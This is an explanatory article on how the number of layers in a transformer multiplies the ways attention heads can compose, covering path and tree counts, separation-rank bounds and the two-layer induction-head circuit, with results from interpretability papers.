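# How the number of layers in a transformer expands the possible compositions of attention heads

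## Attention heads, layers and the three ways heads combine

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all large language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier places in a text to later ones. A head can use the output of heads in lower layers, so heads can form chains, and each added layer multiplies the number of possible chains.

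People often give this multiplication as the reason why deep models can do more than shallow ones. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the source of most of the vocabulary below, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) offered the intuition that depth allows composition, which makes a model expressive. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that deeper models tend to perform better across 132 openly available base models, even after controlling for other aspects of scale. They also asked whether the extra layers build new computations on top of old ones or spread the same computation over more layers, which the correlation cannot settle.

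### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The length of this vector is the model's width. The width is 768 in GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers have studied often since.

The vector at each position is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that every layer adds its output to and every later layer reads from. Because layers only add to the stream, layer 9 can still read what layer 2 wrote, unless a layer in between cancelled it by writing its negative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that any component can therefore influence any component in a later layer, even if the layers are not adjacent. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding, W_U, converts the stream at each position into one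 score per token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine the probabilities of the next token.

A layer consists of attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The MLP multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix to get a larger set of "neurons", typically four times as many as the width of the residual stream. It then applies a non-linear function to each neuron and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original width. The MLP handles each position separately, so only attention heads carry information from one position to another.

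Attention heads move information only from earlier positions to later ones. The causal mask restricts each position to itself and the positions before it, so the fifth token can draw on the first four but not the sixth. A head in layer 1 may write information at position 3 that a head in layer 2 then reads when attending from position 10.

### What one head computes

Write x for the residual stream as a matrix with one row per position. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a head does two things:

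A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ / √d_h)

output = A x W_OV

The first line determines where the head looks. W_QK takes the vector at the position that is reading and the vector at a position it might read from, and returns a score for the pair. It is the product of two smaller matrices: W_Q turns the reading position into a "query", W_K turns each candidate position into a "key", and the score is high where query and key match. The softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them so that each row of A is non-negative and sums to one, with zeros wherever the causal mask forbids reading. A is the attention pattern. The divisor √d_h, where d_h is the dimension of the head (often 64 or 128), only keeps the scores in a convenient range. (Elhage and colleagues store the vectors as columns and so write the score as xᵀ W_QK x. It is the same quantity.)

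The second line determines what the head moves. W_OV is also a product, of W_O and W_V. W_V extracts a "value" from the position the head reads, and W_O writes it into the residual stream at the position that is reading. Multiplying by the attention pattern A mixes positions, while multiplying by W_OV transforms the vector at every position in the same way, regardless of A.

A head splits into a QK circuit, which governs which tokens it attends to, and an OV circuit, which governs what it copies and writes. Elhage and colleagues noticed an effect of this split in one-layer models. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the QK circuit depends only on "keep" and the current word, while the OV circuit depends only on "keep" and the word to predict, so no part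 of the head uses all three words at once.

### Side by side and one after another

All heads in a layer read the same residual stream before the layer adds any of their outputs to it, so a head cannot use the output of another head in its own layer. A head in the next layer can use that output because the residual stream it reads includes it.

Heads in one layer cannot read each other's outputs, but they can still cooperate because their outputs are added together. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on six-token sequences in which one name appears twice and another once. The task was to predict the name that appears once. A one-layer model with one head could do no better than guess between the two names, but a one-layer model with two heads solved the task perfectly. One head's output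 pointed roughly along the sum of the two names and the other's along their difference, so adding them roughly cancelled out the wrong name.

Stacking attention layers lets a head take the result of an earlier head's look-up as input, which parallel heads in a single layer cannot do. That result can enter through any of the head's three input matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V.

**Q-composition** changes what the later head searches for. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani et al., 2025) quotes a standard puzzle: John plays football, the football game is on Sunday, on what day does John play? For simplicity, suppose each fact is stored at a single position that holds both of its parts, such as "John" and "football". A first-layer head at the question's position matches "John" and retrieves "football". A second-layer head at the same position then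 forms its query from "football", finds the second fact and retrieves "Sunday". Without the first head, the second could search only for "John".

**K-composition** changes which positions the later head can attend to. For example, if a first-layer head writes the identity of the previous token into each position, a second-layer head can attend to positions that follow the word *Mr*, even though the tokens at those positions don't contain that information themselves. Induction heads, the best-known product of composition, work this way.

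**V-composition** changes what information the later head moves. For example, suppose two heads, one in each layer, both attend to the previous token. The first copies the word at position 3 into position 4. The second copies the information at position 4, including that word, into position 5. Position 5 therefore receives a word from two positions back, even though each head attends only one position back.

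### Why only V-composition yields a new head

In that last example the two heads behave exactly like a single head that attends two tokens back. The equations show that this holds in general. Let h be a head in layer 1 and g a head in layer 2. Head h adds Aʰ x W_OVʰ to the stream. If g reads this through its value matrix, its output contains the term

Aᵍ Aʰ x W_OVʰ W_OVᵍ

which has the same form as the output of an ordinary head, with Aᵍ Aʰ as the attention pattern and W_OVʰ W_OVᵍ as the OV matrix. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, use the fact that makes the product a legitimate pattern: if the rows of two non-negative matrices each sum to one, so do the rows of their product. The causal mask survives too, since two steps backwards are still a step backwards. Elhage and colleagues call the combination a virtual attention head. They suggest that it may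 explain why they often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and they point to more abstract uses, such as joining "the subject of the clause" with "the previous clause".

However, a virtual head has no weights of its own. Heads h and g determine its attention pattern and its matrix, so changing h also changes every other virtual head that includes h.

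With Q- and K-composition the output of h ends up inside the softmax of g. Write y = x + Aʰ x W_OVʰ for the stream after layer 1, taking h as the only head there. Leaving out the scale factor, the scores of g are

y W_QKᵍ yᵀ = x W_QKᵍ xᵀ + (Aʰ x W_OVʰ) W_QKᵍ xᵀ + x W_QKᵍ (Aʰ x W_OVʰ)ᵀ + (Aʰ x W_OVʰ) W_QKᵍ (Aʰ x W_OVʰ)ᵀ

The first term compares the tokens alone, as a one-layer model would. The second includes h only on the query side (Q-composition), the third includes it only on the key side (K-composition), and the fourth includes it on both sides. The softmax exponentiates the sum of all four terms and divides a fixed total of attention among the positions, so the contribution of h cannot be separated into its own pattern with its own matrix. Head h changes how head g chooses where to look, and a fixed movement of information cannot reproduce that. This also makes Q- and K-composition the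 more interesting candidates for new abilities. V-composition only moves information in two steps, whereas Q- and K-composition make one search depend on the result of another, which is closer to a step in a program.

### A two-layer model as a sum of paths

For a simplified model one can write all of this out exactly. Elhage and colleagues work with attention-only transformers, which have no MLPs, and they set aside biases and layer normalisation (a rescaling of the stream before each read). Take one head h in layer 1 and one head g in layer 2, and let x now stand for the token vectors before layer 1. Multiplying out the two layers gives the logits as a sum:

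| Path | Term |
|---|---|
| Direct path, no heads | x W_U |
| Head h alone | Aʰ x W_OVʰ W_U |
| Head g alone | Aᵍ x W_OVᵍ W_U |
| h, then g (virtual head) | Aᵍ Aʰ x W_OVʰ W_OVᵍ W_U |

Each row is a path, a route from input token to output that passes through at most one head per layer. The length of a path is the number of heads on it. With more heads in each layer, the table has a row for every single head and a row for every pair of a first-layer head with a second-layer head. A model with twelve heads per layer has 144 such pairs. For a model of L layers, Dong and colleagues define a path as a list of L choices, one per layer, where each choice is either one of the layer's H heads or a skip. Each additional layer therefore multiplies the number of paths by H + 1.

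The short paths are easy to interpret. The direct path uses only the current token, so it can only learn which words tend to follow it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A path through a single first-layer head also uses one earlier token.

The term for head g alone contains only one head, but its attention pattern Aᵍ comes from the scores above, which may depend on everything layer 1 did. A two-step search by Q- or K-composition therefore appears in the table as a path of length one. The expansion is linear only if the attention patterns are held fixed at the values they took on a given text. Path length counts how many times heads moved information, and it can badly understate how many steps went into choosing where to move it from.

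MLPs apply a non-linear function that can't be multiplied through, so the sum over attention paths is no longer exact for a full model. Heads still read the outputs of earlier heads through their queries, keys and values, but they also read what the MLPs compute from those outputs. Elhage and colleagues consider the difficulty with MLPs the main weakness of their approach, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

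### Representable, learned and used

The number of paths depends only on the architecture, so it is the same in a model with random weights as in a trained one. The claim that depth brings new abilities also depends on whether a given depth makes a task possible, whether training finds the solution, and whether large models actually work that way.

A task is representable at a given depth if some setting of the weights solves it. This can be proved by constructing such weights, or disproved by showing that none exist. Wang and colleagues construct a transformer that solves long chains of look-ups, in which each of k rounds pairs a link given in the prompt with one that the model must store in its weights. Their transformer is very wide, has no causal mask, and uses log₂ k + 1 layers with one head each, so four layers can handle eight rounds.

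A task is learned if training finds such a setting, and the same paper shows that a setting can exist but be hard to find. Wang and colleagues prove that learners that obtain only noisy averages over the data, a common mathematical stand-in for gradient descent, need resources that grow exponentially with k to learn the task from k-round examples alone. With the same layers but shorter chains added to the training data, gradient descent provably succeeds with resources that grow only polynomially with k.

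A trained model may use composition even when the task doesn't require it. Adhikari trained a model with two layers, each with one head, to pick out the unrepeated name. Two heads working in parallel are known to be sufficient for this task, so the second layer could have ignored the first. But after training, the second head relied on the first, mainly through its queries and keys.

It is harder to establish which combinations a large model uses. Each head works in a small subspace of the residual stream, 64 dimensions out of 768 in GPT-2 small, so one head can easily write to a subspace that another doesn't read. Elhage and colleagues therefore score each pair by the size of the product of the two heads' matrices relative to the sizes of the individual matrices. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computed this score for every eligible pair of heads in seven models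 from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. Between 70 and 89 per cent of the pairs scored far from the value expected for randomly rotated heads. Some were strongly coupled, while others were less aligned than chance, as though training had kept them apart. This is good evidence that training shapes the connections between heads. But Wang stresses that the map shows only which connections the weights permit, and doesn't establish which of them the model uses on a given text.

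Finding out how a model uses its layers requires intervening while it runs, for instance by skipping a layer and measuring what changes in the layers above it. Csordás and colleagues did this mostly on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and found no sign that it used more of its depth for problems with more steps. A follow-up, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), similarly reports that larger models repeat the same pattern of use over more layers.

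## How many combinations of heads a given number of layers allows

Doubling the number of same-sized layers in a model doubles the number of heads but more than doubles the number of ways to chain them. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of virtual heads that combine two heads grows quadratically with the number of layers, the number that combine three grows cubically, and so on, so they expect virtual heads to matter more in large models. An ordinary head has its own attention pattern and can copy 64 or more dimensions, which is far more than a model needs for a small job such as checking nearby verbs for the past tense. A virtual head needs no extra weights, so it would suit jobs too small to justify a separate head.

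### Counting paths

Take a model with L layers and H heads in each. A path of length n passes through heads in n different layers. There are C(L, n) = L! / (n! (L − n)!) ways to choose the layers and H ways to choose a head in each, so

number of paths of length n = C(L, n) · Hⁿ

For a fixed n this is a polynomial in L whose highest power is Lⁿ, which gives the linear, quadratic and cubic growth above. Adding up all lengths from 0 to L gives, by the binomial theorem,

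total number of paths = (1 + H)^L

The 1 stands for skipping a layer. Elhage and colleagues note that one can treat the skip as an extra "identity head", which attends only to its own position and copies everything unchanged. A layer of 12 heads then offers 13 choices. Without skip connections, every path would pass through a head in every layer, leaving only the H^L full-length paths, as Dong and colleagues note.

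GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. The table compares it with models of 13 and 24 such layers.

| Heads on the path | 12 layers | 13 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 156 | 288 |
| 2 | 9,504 | 11,232 | 39,744 |
| 3 | 380,160 | 494,208 | 3,497,472 |
| Any number, including 0 | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |

The thirteenth layer adds 8 per cent more heads, 18 per cent more pairs and 30 per cent more triples, but it multiplies the total number of paths by 13. The total grows exponentially only because it includes paths of every length, and each new layer makes a longer path possible.

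Most paths are therefore very long. In the 12-layer model, about three quarters of all paths pass through 11 or 12 heads, and only about one in 60 million passes through three or fewer. If useful circuits mostly involve two or three heads, the relevant number of paths grows only quadratically or cubically with the number of layers. Experiments by Dong and colleagues on small models suggest that short paths do carry most of the useful signal.

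The total also depends heavily on how many heads share a layer. With 144 heads in a single layer, there are 145 paths. Two layers of 72 heads give 5,329, and 144 layers of one head each give 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³. If head size and the width of the residual stream stay the same, all these models have as many attention parameters as GPT-2 small. The last has about 10³⁰ times as many paths as GPT-2 small, but it is not necessarily more capable by the same factor.

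### New kinds of chain and more copies of old ones

The path count covers only V-composition, but each head in a chain can feed the next head's query, key or value. A chain of n heads has n − 1 links, so its heads can combine in 3^(n−1) ways. Two heads can combine in 3 ways, three heads in 9, and twelve heads in 177,147.

These patterns are kinds of chain, whereas the 9,504 pairs in GPT-2 small are instances. The 144 pairs in a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer already cover all three kinds. Going from two layers to twelve multiplies the number of pairs by 66 but adds no new kind of pair. The extra instances may still be useful, since different pairs can detect different things. But a new kind of chain has to be longer than any the model could already form, which requires adding a layer rather than adding heads to existing layers.

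If a single head counts as a pattern too, L layers allow 1 + 3 + … + 3^(L−1) = (3^L − 1)/2 patterns. That is 4 for two layers, 13 for three and 265,720 for twelve. This number also grows exponentially, but it doesn't depend on how many heads each layer has.

### When query, key and value each have their own history

A head uses three inputs at once (its query, key and value), but a chain follows only one of them. A head in layer 2 could take its query from one first-layer head, its key from another and its value from a third. Tracing all the inputs back therefore gives a tree that splits three ways at every head.

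Let T(l) be the number of different trees that can end in the residual stream after layer l. A tree may skip layer l, in which case it is one of the T(l − 1) earlier trees. Otherwise it ends in one of the H heads of layer l, with any earlier tree as the history of the query, any as the history of the key and any as the history of the value. So

T(l) = T(l − 1) + H · T(l − 1)³, with T(0) = 1

With 12 heads per layer there are 13 trees after layer 1: the bare token, plus one tree for each head. In layer 2 each head has 13 options for its query, 13 for its key and 13 for its value, so the 12 heads produce 12 × 13³ = 26,364 trees. The 13 trees that skip the layer bring the total to 26,377. (The four terms in the attention score of the previous section were the simplest case of this. With only one head in layer 1, there were two options on the query side and two on the key side.)

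| Layers | Paths | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 169 | 26,377 |
| 3 | 2,197 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4 | 28,561 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁴ |

Three layers allow about nine times as many trees as GPT-2 small has paths in all of its 12 layers. Each further layer roughly cubes the number of trees, so the number has about three times as many digits. This is doubly exponential growth.

*The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020) analyses a simplified transformer in which these trees appear directly in the algebra. This transformer has no softmax, so a head multiplies its score by the value. The score is the product of a query and a key, so the head's output is a product of three copies of the layer's input. Each layer therefore triples the degree of the polynomial it receives, and after L layers the output has degree 3^L in the token vectors.

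Without skip connections, their expansion of the model has H^((3^L−1)/2) terms, one for each way of filling a complete tree with heads. The exponent is the number of heads in the tree, which equals the number of link patterns above because exactly one pattern leads from each position in the tree to the top. With skip connections, branches can also stop early, which adds terms for smaller trees.

In this simplified model, the output is the sum of all the trees. The softmax in a real transformer prevents the output from being written as that sum, for the same reason that Q- and K-composition yield no virtual heads.

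Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, A and B, and both have a score of 0, so each gets half. If an earlier head adds 2 to A's score, A's share rises from 50 to 88 per cent. If a second earlier head adds another 2, it rises only from 88 to 98 per cent. Because the effect of each branch depends on the other branches, the output can't be divided into separate contributions from each tree. For a real transformer, the tree count is the number of routes by which heads can influence the output.

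### Why the counts overstate capacity

GPT-2 small has about 28 million attention parameters, from four 768 × 768 matrices in each of its 12 layers. There are roughly 800,000 paths for every parameter, so training cannot set each path independently. *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory of Transformers* (Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that the number of parameters grows linearly with depth while the number of paths grows exponentially.

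Paths that share a head also share its weights, so they can't all vary independently. Suppose each head multiplies its input by a number. The two heads in layer 1 multiply by 2 and 3, and the two in layer 2 multiply by 5 and 7. The four two-head paths then multiply by 10, 14, 15 and 21. The first three products determine the fourth, since 14 × 15 / 10 = 21, so no choice of weights could change the last path without changing at least one of the others. In GPT-2 small, each head lies on one path in 13, or about 1.8 × 10¹² paths, and a change to its value or output matrix affects all of them.

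The extra paths can still be useful. Tiberi and colleagues study a simplified transformer without MLPs, in which every head computes its attention pattern from the raw input, so that only V-composition remains. They work out how training weights the paths when the attention patterns are fixed. When the network is extremely wide compared with the number of training examples, all paths receive equal weight whatever the task. At more realistic widths, training gives more weight to paths that help with the task and makes use of similarities between paths, which improved generalisation in their experiments with a synthetic task and image classification. Some paths were dispensable, since they could shrink a trained network by removing the heads that were less relevant according to their theory.

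Head size is another limit. Each W_OV matrix in GPT-2 small has rank at most 64, so it passes on at most 64 independent directions out of 768. The rank of a chain of these matrices can't exceed the lowest rank among them, and the chain passes on only the part of each head's output that the next head reads. If heads read from randomly oriented subspaces, each head after the first would pick up on average a twelfth of the squared length of what the previous one wrote. The signal through a long chain would therefore shrink quickly unless training made the weights larger or aligned the heads, as Wang's map suggests it does for some pairs.

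All the chains must also share one residual stream. The 12 heads of a single layer in GPT-2 small can together write to 768 dimensions, the stream's full width. MLPs make the stream more crowded. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain 100 times as many MLP neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the layers above contain the same number. They saw hints that some heads and neurons free up room by erasing what earlier layers wrote, which would disrupt any chain in which a later head still had to read the erased information.

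Finally, MLPs sit between the attention layers. Counting each MLP as an optional step in a route would double the choices per layer to 26 and give about 10¹⁷ routes through GPT-2 small. But because MLPs are non-linear, these routes don't contribute separately either. The path count can also be too low, since an MLP may turn a head's output into something that no product of head matrices could produce.

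### Separation rank and the limit that width sets

A better measure of capacity would stop rising when additional trees merely repeat what other trees already do. Levine and colleagues use the separation rank, a measure from numerical analysis. Divide the positions in the input into two equal halves, A and B. The separation rank of a function y is the smallest number R for which

y = g₁(A) · g′₁(B) + g₂(A) · g′₂(B) + … + g_R(A) · g′_R(B)

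where each g depends only on the first half and each g′ only on the second. A function of rank 1 is a single product, and it can't take account of whether the two halves fit together. Comparing a vector a from one half with a vector b from the other by their dot product, a₁b₁ + … + a_d b_d, requires d products, so its rank is d. The higher the rank, the more dependencies between the halves a function can express. Levine and colleagues prove that in their model the rank is the same however one divides the positions into equal halves, so distant words count as much as neighbours.

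In a model of width d with H heads per layer and L layers, where L is less than log₃ d, the separation rank is at most (d + H)^((3^L − 1)/2). The exponent is again the number of heads in a complete tree. For width 768 and 12 heads, the limit is 780 with one layer, 780⁴ with two and 780¹³ with three. Levine and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows doubly exponentially with depth while L stays well below log₃ d. Because depth affects the exponent and width affects only the base, a shallower network could compute the same function only if its width grew doubly exponentially with the ratio of the two depths.

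At log₃ d layers, the degree 3^L of the polynomial reaches the width d, and the separation rank starts to grow more slowly with depth. Each tree contributes products of input coordinates, and identical products from different trees merge into a single term. Because each position has only d coordinates, the number of different products grows more slowly than the number of trees. Levine and colleagues prove that beyond this threshold the base-3 logarithm of the separation rank lies roughly between ½ · d · L and 2 · d · L, so width and depth play similar roles. A shallower network can then exceed a deeper network's separation rank with only a polynomial increase in width. Whether it could also reproduce the deeper network's function exactly is an open question.

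The threshold rises very slowly with width, from 6.0 layers at width 768 to 8.6 layers at width 12,288, the width of the 96-layer GPT-3 that OpenAI released in 2020. A 12-layer model would need a width of more than 531,441 to stay below the threshold. Levine and colleagues argue that the threshold is low because composing attention layers is so effective that a few layers reach the limit of what the width can support.

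Navon and Bronstein (2022), in *Transformer Vs. MLP-Mixer*, apply the same measure to MLP-Mixer, which mixes positions with fixed matrices instead of attention. In their analysis, each MLP-Mixer layer squares its input, which doubles the degree, while each attention layer multiplies three copies, which triples it. They conclude that MLP-Mixer needs at least 1.58 layers for every attention layer to avoid falling exponentially behind, because it takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 doublings to match one tripling. Much of attention's advantage on this measure therefore comes from having a query, a key and a value that can all depend on earlier layers.

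### How well the threshold fits real transformers

The theorems describe a model without softmax, layer normalisation or the MLPs' non-linear function. Levine and colleagues defend these omissions with earlier experiments. Press and colleagues (2019) moved all of a transformer's attention layers in front of all its MLPs and measured a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 18.82, compared with 18.63 for the usual order. This is decent evidence that attention can do most of the mixing between positions without MLPs in between.

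Removing the softmax is harder to justify. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which models without it did about as well as models with it on almost all of a set of synthetic tasks. But the proof of the upper limit beyond the threshold relies on counting the terms of a polynomial. A softmax is not a polynomial, so the proof does not establish the limit for a real transformer.

The bounds also hold for almost every setting of the weights, including random ones. They therefore describe what a network can represent and don't establish what it learns in training. The separation rank counts every term needed for exact equality, however small, so a high rank may not noticeably change the predictions.

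Levine and colleagues therefore tested the idea on ordinary transformers, with all the omitted parts put back. They trained models with 6 to 48 layers and between one million and 600 million parameters, and compared models of equal size but different depth. Among small models extra depth did not help, and sometimes it made predictions worse, which the theory had not predicted. Once the models were wide enough, the deeper ones did better. The width at which this happened rose exponentially with depth, and six measured transitions fit the formula

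ln d = 5.039 + 0.0555 · L

closely (R² = 0.998). This supports the predicted form of the relation, at least over the tested range, where the formula puts the transitions at widths of roughly 200 to 1,100.

Solving the formula for L puts the transition at about 29 layers for width 768 and 79 for width 12,288, much deeper than the theorem's thresholds of 6.0 and 8.6. Tripling the width raises the threshold by one layer in the theorem, but by about 20 in the experiments.

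The theoretical threshold and the fit imply different depths for a model with the shape of GPT-2 small. Its 12 layers are well past the threshold, where depth should have lost its special advantage. But under the fit, the best shape for the smallest GPT-3 model, which has the same depth and width, is 23 layers with a width of only 555. For the largest GPT-3 model, the fit gives 80 layers instead of 96, though this extrapolates from 600 million parameters to 175 billion. So log₃ d is a poor guide to how many layers a real model should have, even if the useful depth does grow with the logarithm of the width.

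The threshold can also depend on the input. *Which transformer architecture fits my data?* (2021) proves a bound that replaces the width with the embedding rank whenever the rank is smaller. The embedding rank is the number of independent directions that the token vectors span. For example, a model that reads raw bytes has only 256 tokens, so at width 768 their vectors span at most a third of the dimensions. The model then makes poor use of the remaining width, and depth has an advantage even beyond log₃ d layers.

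## Induction heads, which need two layers

A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 pairs of heads with one head from each layer. Each pair can compose in three ways, which gives 432 possible links. Small two-layer models are simple enough for researchers to check which of these links the trained models use. Researchers keep finding the same circuit, in which two heads together look up how a pattern continued earlier in the text.

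### What one layer can do

Elhage and colleagues found that a one-layer attention-only transformer amounts to a large table of statistics. Its direct path stores bigrams (which tokens tend to follow which). Its heads store skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which a token A earlier in the text changes the chance that C follows the current token B. Examples are "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", which a single head mixes up. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the OV circuit of one head expands into a table of 2.5 billion entries.

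Most heads use their part of the table for copying. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly raised the probability of whatever token they attended to. A word therefore becomes more likely once it has appeared, but only where the statistics of the training text make it plausible.

Copying can also complete a word. Some tokenisers store "Ralph" as a single token when a space precedes it, but split it into "R" and "alph" when there is none. Elhage and colleagues saw heads that attend from "R" back to the earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". This works because the weights store that triple, and they have no useful entry for an invented name that never occurred in training.

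To complete an unfamiliar name, a model has to find where the current token occurred before and read the token after it. It therefore has to attend to the position whose preceding token matches the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) explains that a single head can't select this position, because the score it gives a position depends only on the token there and the current token. A head in an earlier layer first has to copy information about the preceding token into that position.

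### How two heads complete a pattern

Suppose a tokeniser splits the surname Dursley into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text so far is "Dursley and Durs". The model has to predict "ley" at position 7. A first-layer head that always attends to the previous token writes that token's identity into each position. A second-layer head, the induction head, then compares the current token, "urs", with what the first head wrote.

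| Position | Token | Written by the previous-token head | Score from position 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | start marker | 0 |
| 2 | D | start marker | 0 |
| 3 | urs | D | 0 |
| 4 | ley | urs | 8 |
| 5 | and | ley | 0 |
| 6 | D | and | 0 |
| 7 | urs | D | 0 |

With these illustrative scores, the softmax gives position 4 about 99.8 per cent of the attention. The induction head's OV circuit then copies the token at position 4, "ley", by raising its logit. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the start marker and do nothing.

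The link between the two heads is K-composition. Call the previous-token head h and the induction head g. When h attends only to the previous token, the K-composition term in the attention scores of g becomes

score(i, j) = x_i W_QKᵍ (W_OVʰ)ᵀ x_{j−1}ᵀ

where x_i is the vector of the token at position i. Position i scores position j by the token at j − 1. For this to work, the matrix W_QKᵍ (W_OVʰ)ᵀ must give a high score when the two tokens are the same and a low score otherwise. Nothing in the rule depends on which tokens they are, so it applies to names the model has never seen.

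In the sum of paths, this two-step search has length one, since "ley" moves only once, from position 4 to position 7.

V-composition can't use the more obvious method of going to the earlier "urs" at position 3 and stepping forward to "ley". Xu, Cheng and colleagues point out in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) that when a virtual head moves information from position 4 to position 7, the causal mask limits every intermediate position to the range 4 to 7. Position 3 is outside that range, so the information about "urs" has to move forward to position 4 first.

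Q-composition could work in models whose residual stream records each token's position. A first-layer head could fetch the number 3 from the earlier "urs", and a second-layer head could use it to search for position 4. Elhage and colleagues mention that models of this kind have a second algorithm for induction. Their own models can't use this algorithm, because they add positional information only when computing queries and keys, so no head can copy that information.

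Two layers with one attention head each are enough to form an induction head. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a model of this size to predict an item's label from earlier item-label pairs. The model had no MLPs, which the paper describes as neither necessary nor useful for the task.

### Finding the link in the weights

To find the links that training had made, Elhage and colleagues computed their composition score for each pair of heads. For K-composition it is

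‖W_QKᵍ (W_OVʰ)ᵀ‖ / (‖W_QKᵍ‖ · ‖W_OVʰ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For Q-composition the product in the numerator is W_OVʰ W_QKᵍ, and for V-composition it is W_OVʰ W_OVᵍ. They then subtract the score they would expect from random matrices of the same shape.

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed in detail, the only composition that stood out was K-composition between the induction heads in the second layer and a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token. If the model had 12 heads per layer, as most of theirs did, that is at most 12 of the 432 possible links, counting Q-, K- and V-composition separately. Virtual heads also contributed little to the model's predictions. Most second-layer heads took no substantial part in composition and worked roughly as additional skip-trigram heads.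 Elhage and colleagues speculate that a few induction heads helped the model more than the skip-trigram heads they displaced, but that no other kind of composition did.

They later published a correction because these scores contained an error. Their software had reordered the matrices in each product to save time. This kind of reordering preserves a product's trace and eigenvalues but can change its Frobenius norm. For example, AB can be zero when BA is not. The faulty score happened to be high for composition between a previous-token head and an induction head, and it filtered out other kinds of composition.

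The corrected scores confirmed that the previous-token head was important. They also showed more composition than the one isolated link Elhage and colleagues had first reported, mainly because two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The extra links they describe still serve induction.

A high K-composition score shows that two heads are connected, but not what the connection does. For induction, the matching matrix and the OV matrix should both map tokens roughly to themselves, so their eigenvalues should be mostly positive. Both matrices had strongly positive eigenvalues in all the induction heads. Elhage and colleagues had chosen these heads for their large K-composition, which created some risk of circular reasoning. But a large product could also have had negative eigenvalues, so the positive sign is separate evidence for the mechanism.

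### Testing the mechanism on running models

Elhage and colleagues also gave the model a sequence of tokens drawn uniformly at random from its vocabulary and repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Learned word statistics can't easily explain this, since they don't apply to random tokens. Olsson and colleagues later used this test to define induction heads as heads that, on repeated random sequences, attend to the token that came next last time and make the model more likely to predict it. The definition is convenient for large models, whose weights are hard to interpret, but meeting it doesn't show which earlier heads a head depends on.

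Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning, which they defined as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 nats. Induction heads appeared during the same period, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The one-layer models never formed induction heads and gained little in-context learning. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

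Olsson and colleagues published their paper with a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. His group found the same two kinds of head in its own two-layer attention-only models, often one of each. Removing one of these heads raises the model's loss (its prediction error). To test the mechanism, the group replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and measured how much of that increase this avoided. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token avoided 99 per cent of it.

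The simple rule that the induction head attends to the start marker and to exact matches of one token recovered about 65 per cent. Allowing the head to match two tokens in a row recovered a further 10 per cent. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can also represent longer matches.

Redwood Research's *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports a stricter test on a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. The researchers fed the induction heads an unrelated text, which raised the loss on suitable examples from 0.160 to 0.213. They then restored only the inputs that a given explanation treats as relevant and measured how much of the increase this reversed. In the simple explanation, queries and values come directly from the tokens, and keys come only from the previous-token head. The table shows how much of the increase the researchers reversed when they restricted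 the queries, keys or values alone, and all three together.

| Inputs to the induction heads | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, with average attention to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the full output of the previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

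The simple explanation does much worse here than in Scherlis's test because this experiment cut every route into the induction heads that the explanation left out. Scherlis replaced the attention scores of one head and let the rest of the model run normally.

The queries fit the simple explanation least well because they also draw on first-layer heads. This is Q-composition, but most of it doesn't seem to add another search. Three of the first-layer heads involved attend mostly to copies of the current token. Treating these heads as if they always attended to the current token, while keeping the last three tokens for the other heads, still recovered 97 per cent on the query side. These three heads mainly re-encode a token that the induction head could already read, so counting links between heads can overstate how many steps a model's computation has.

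### Several heads for the same job

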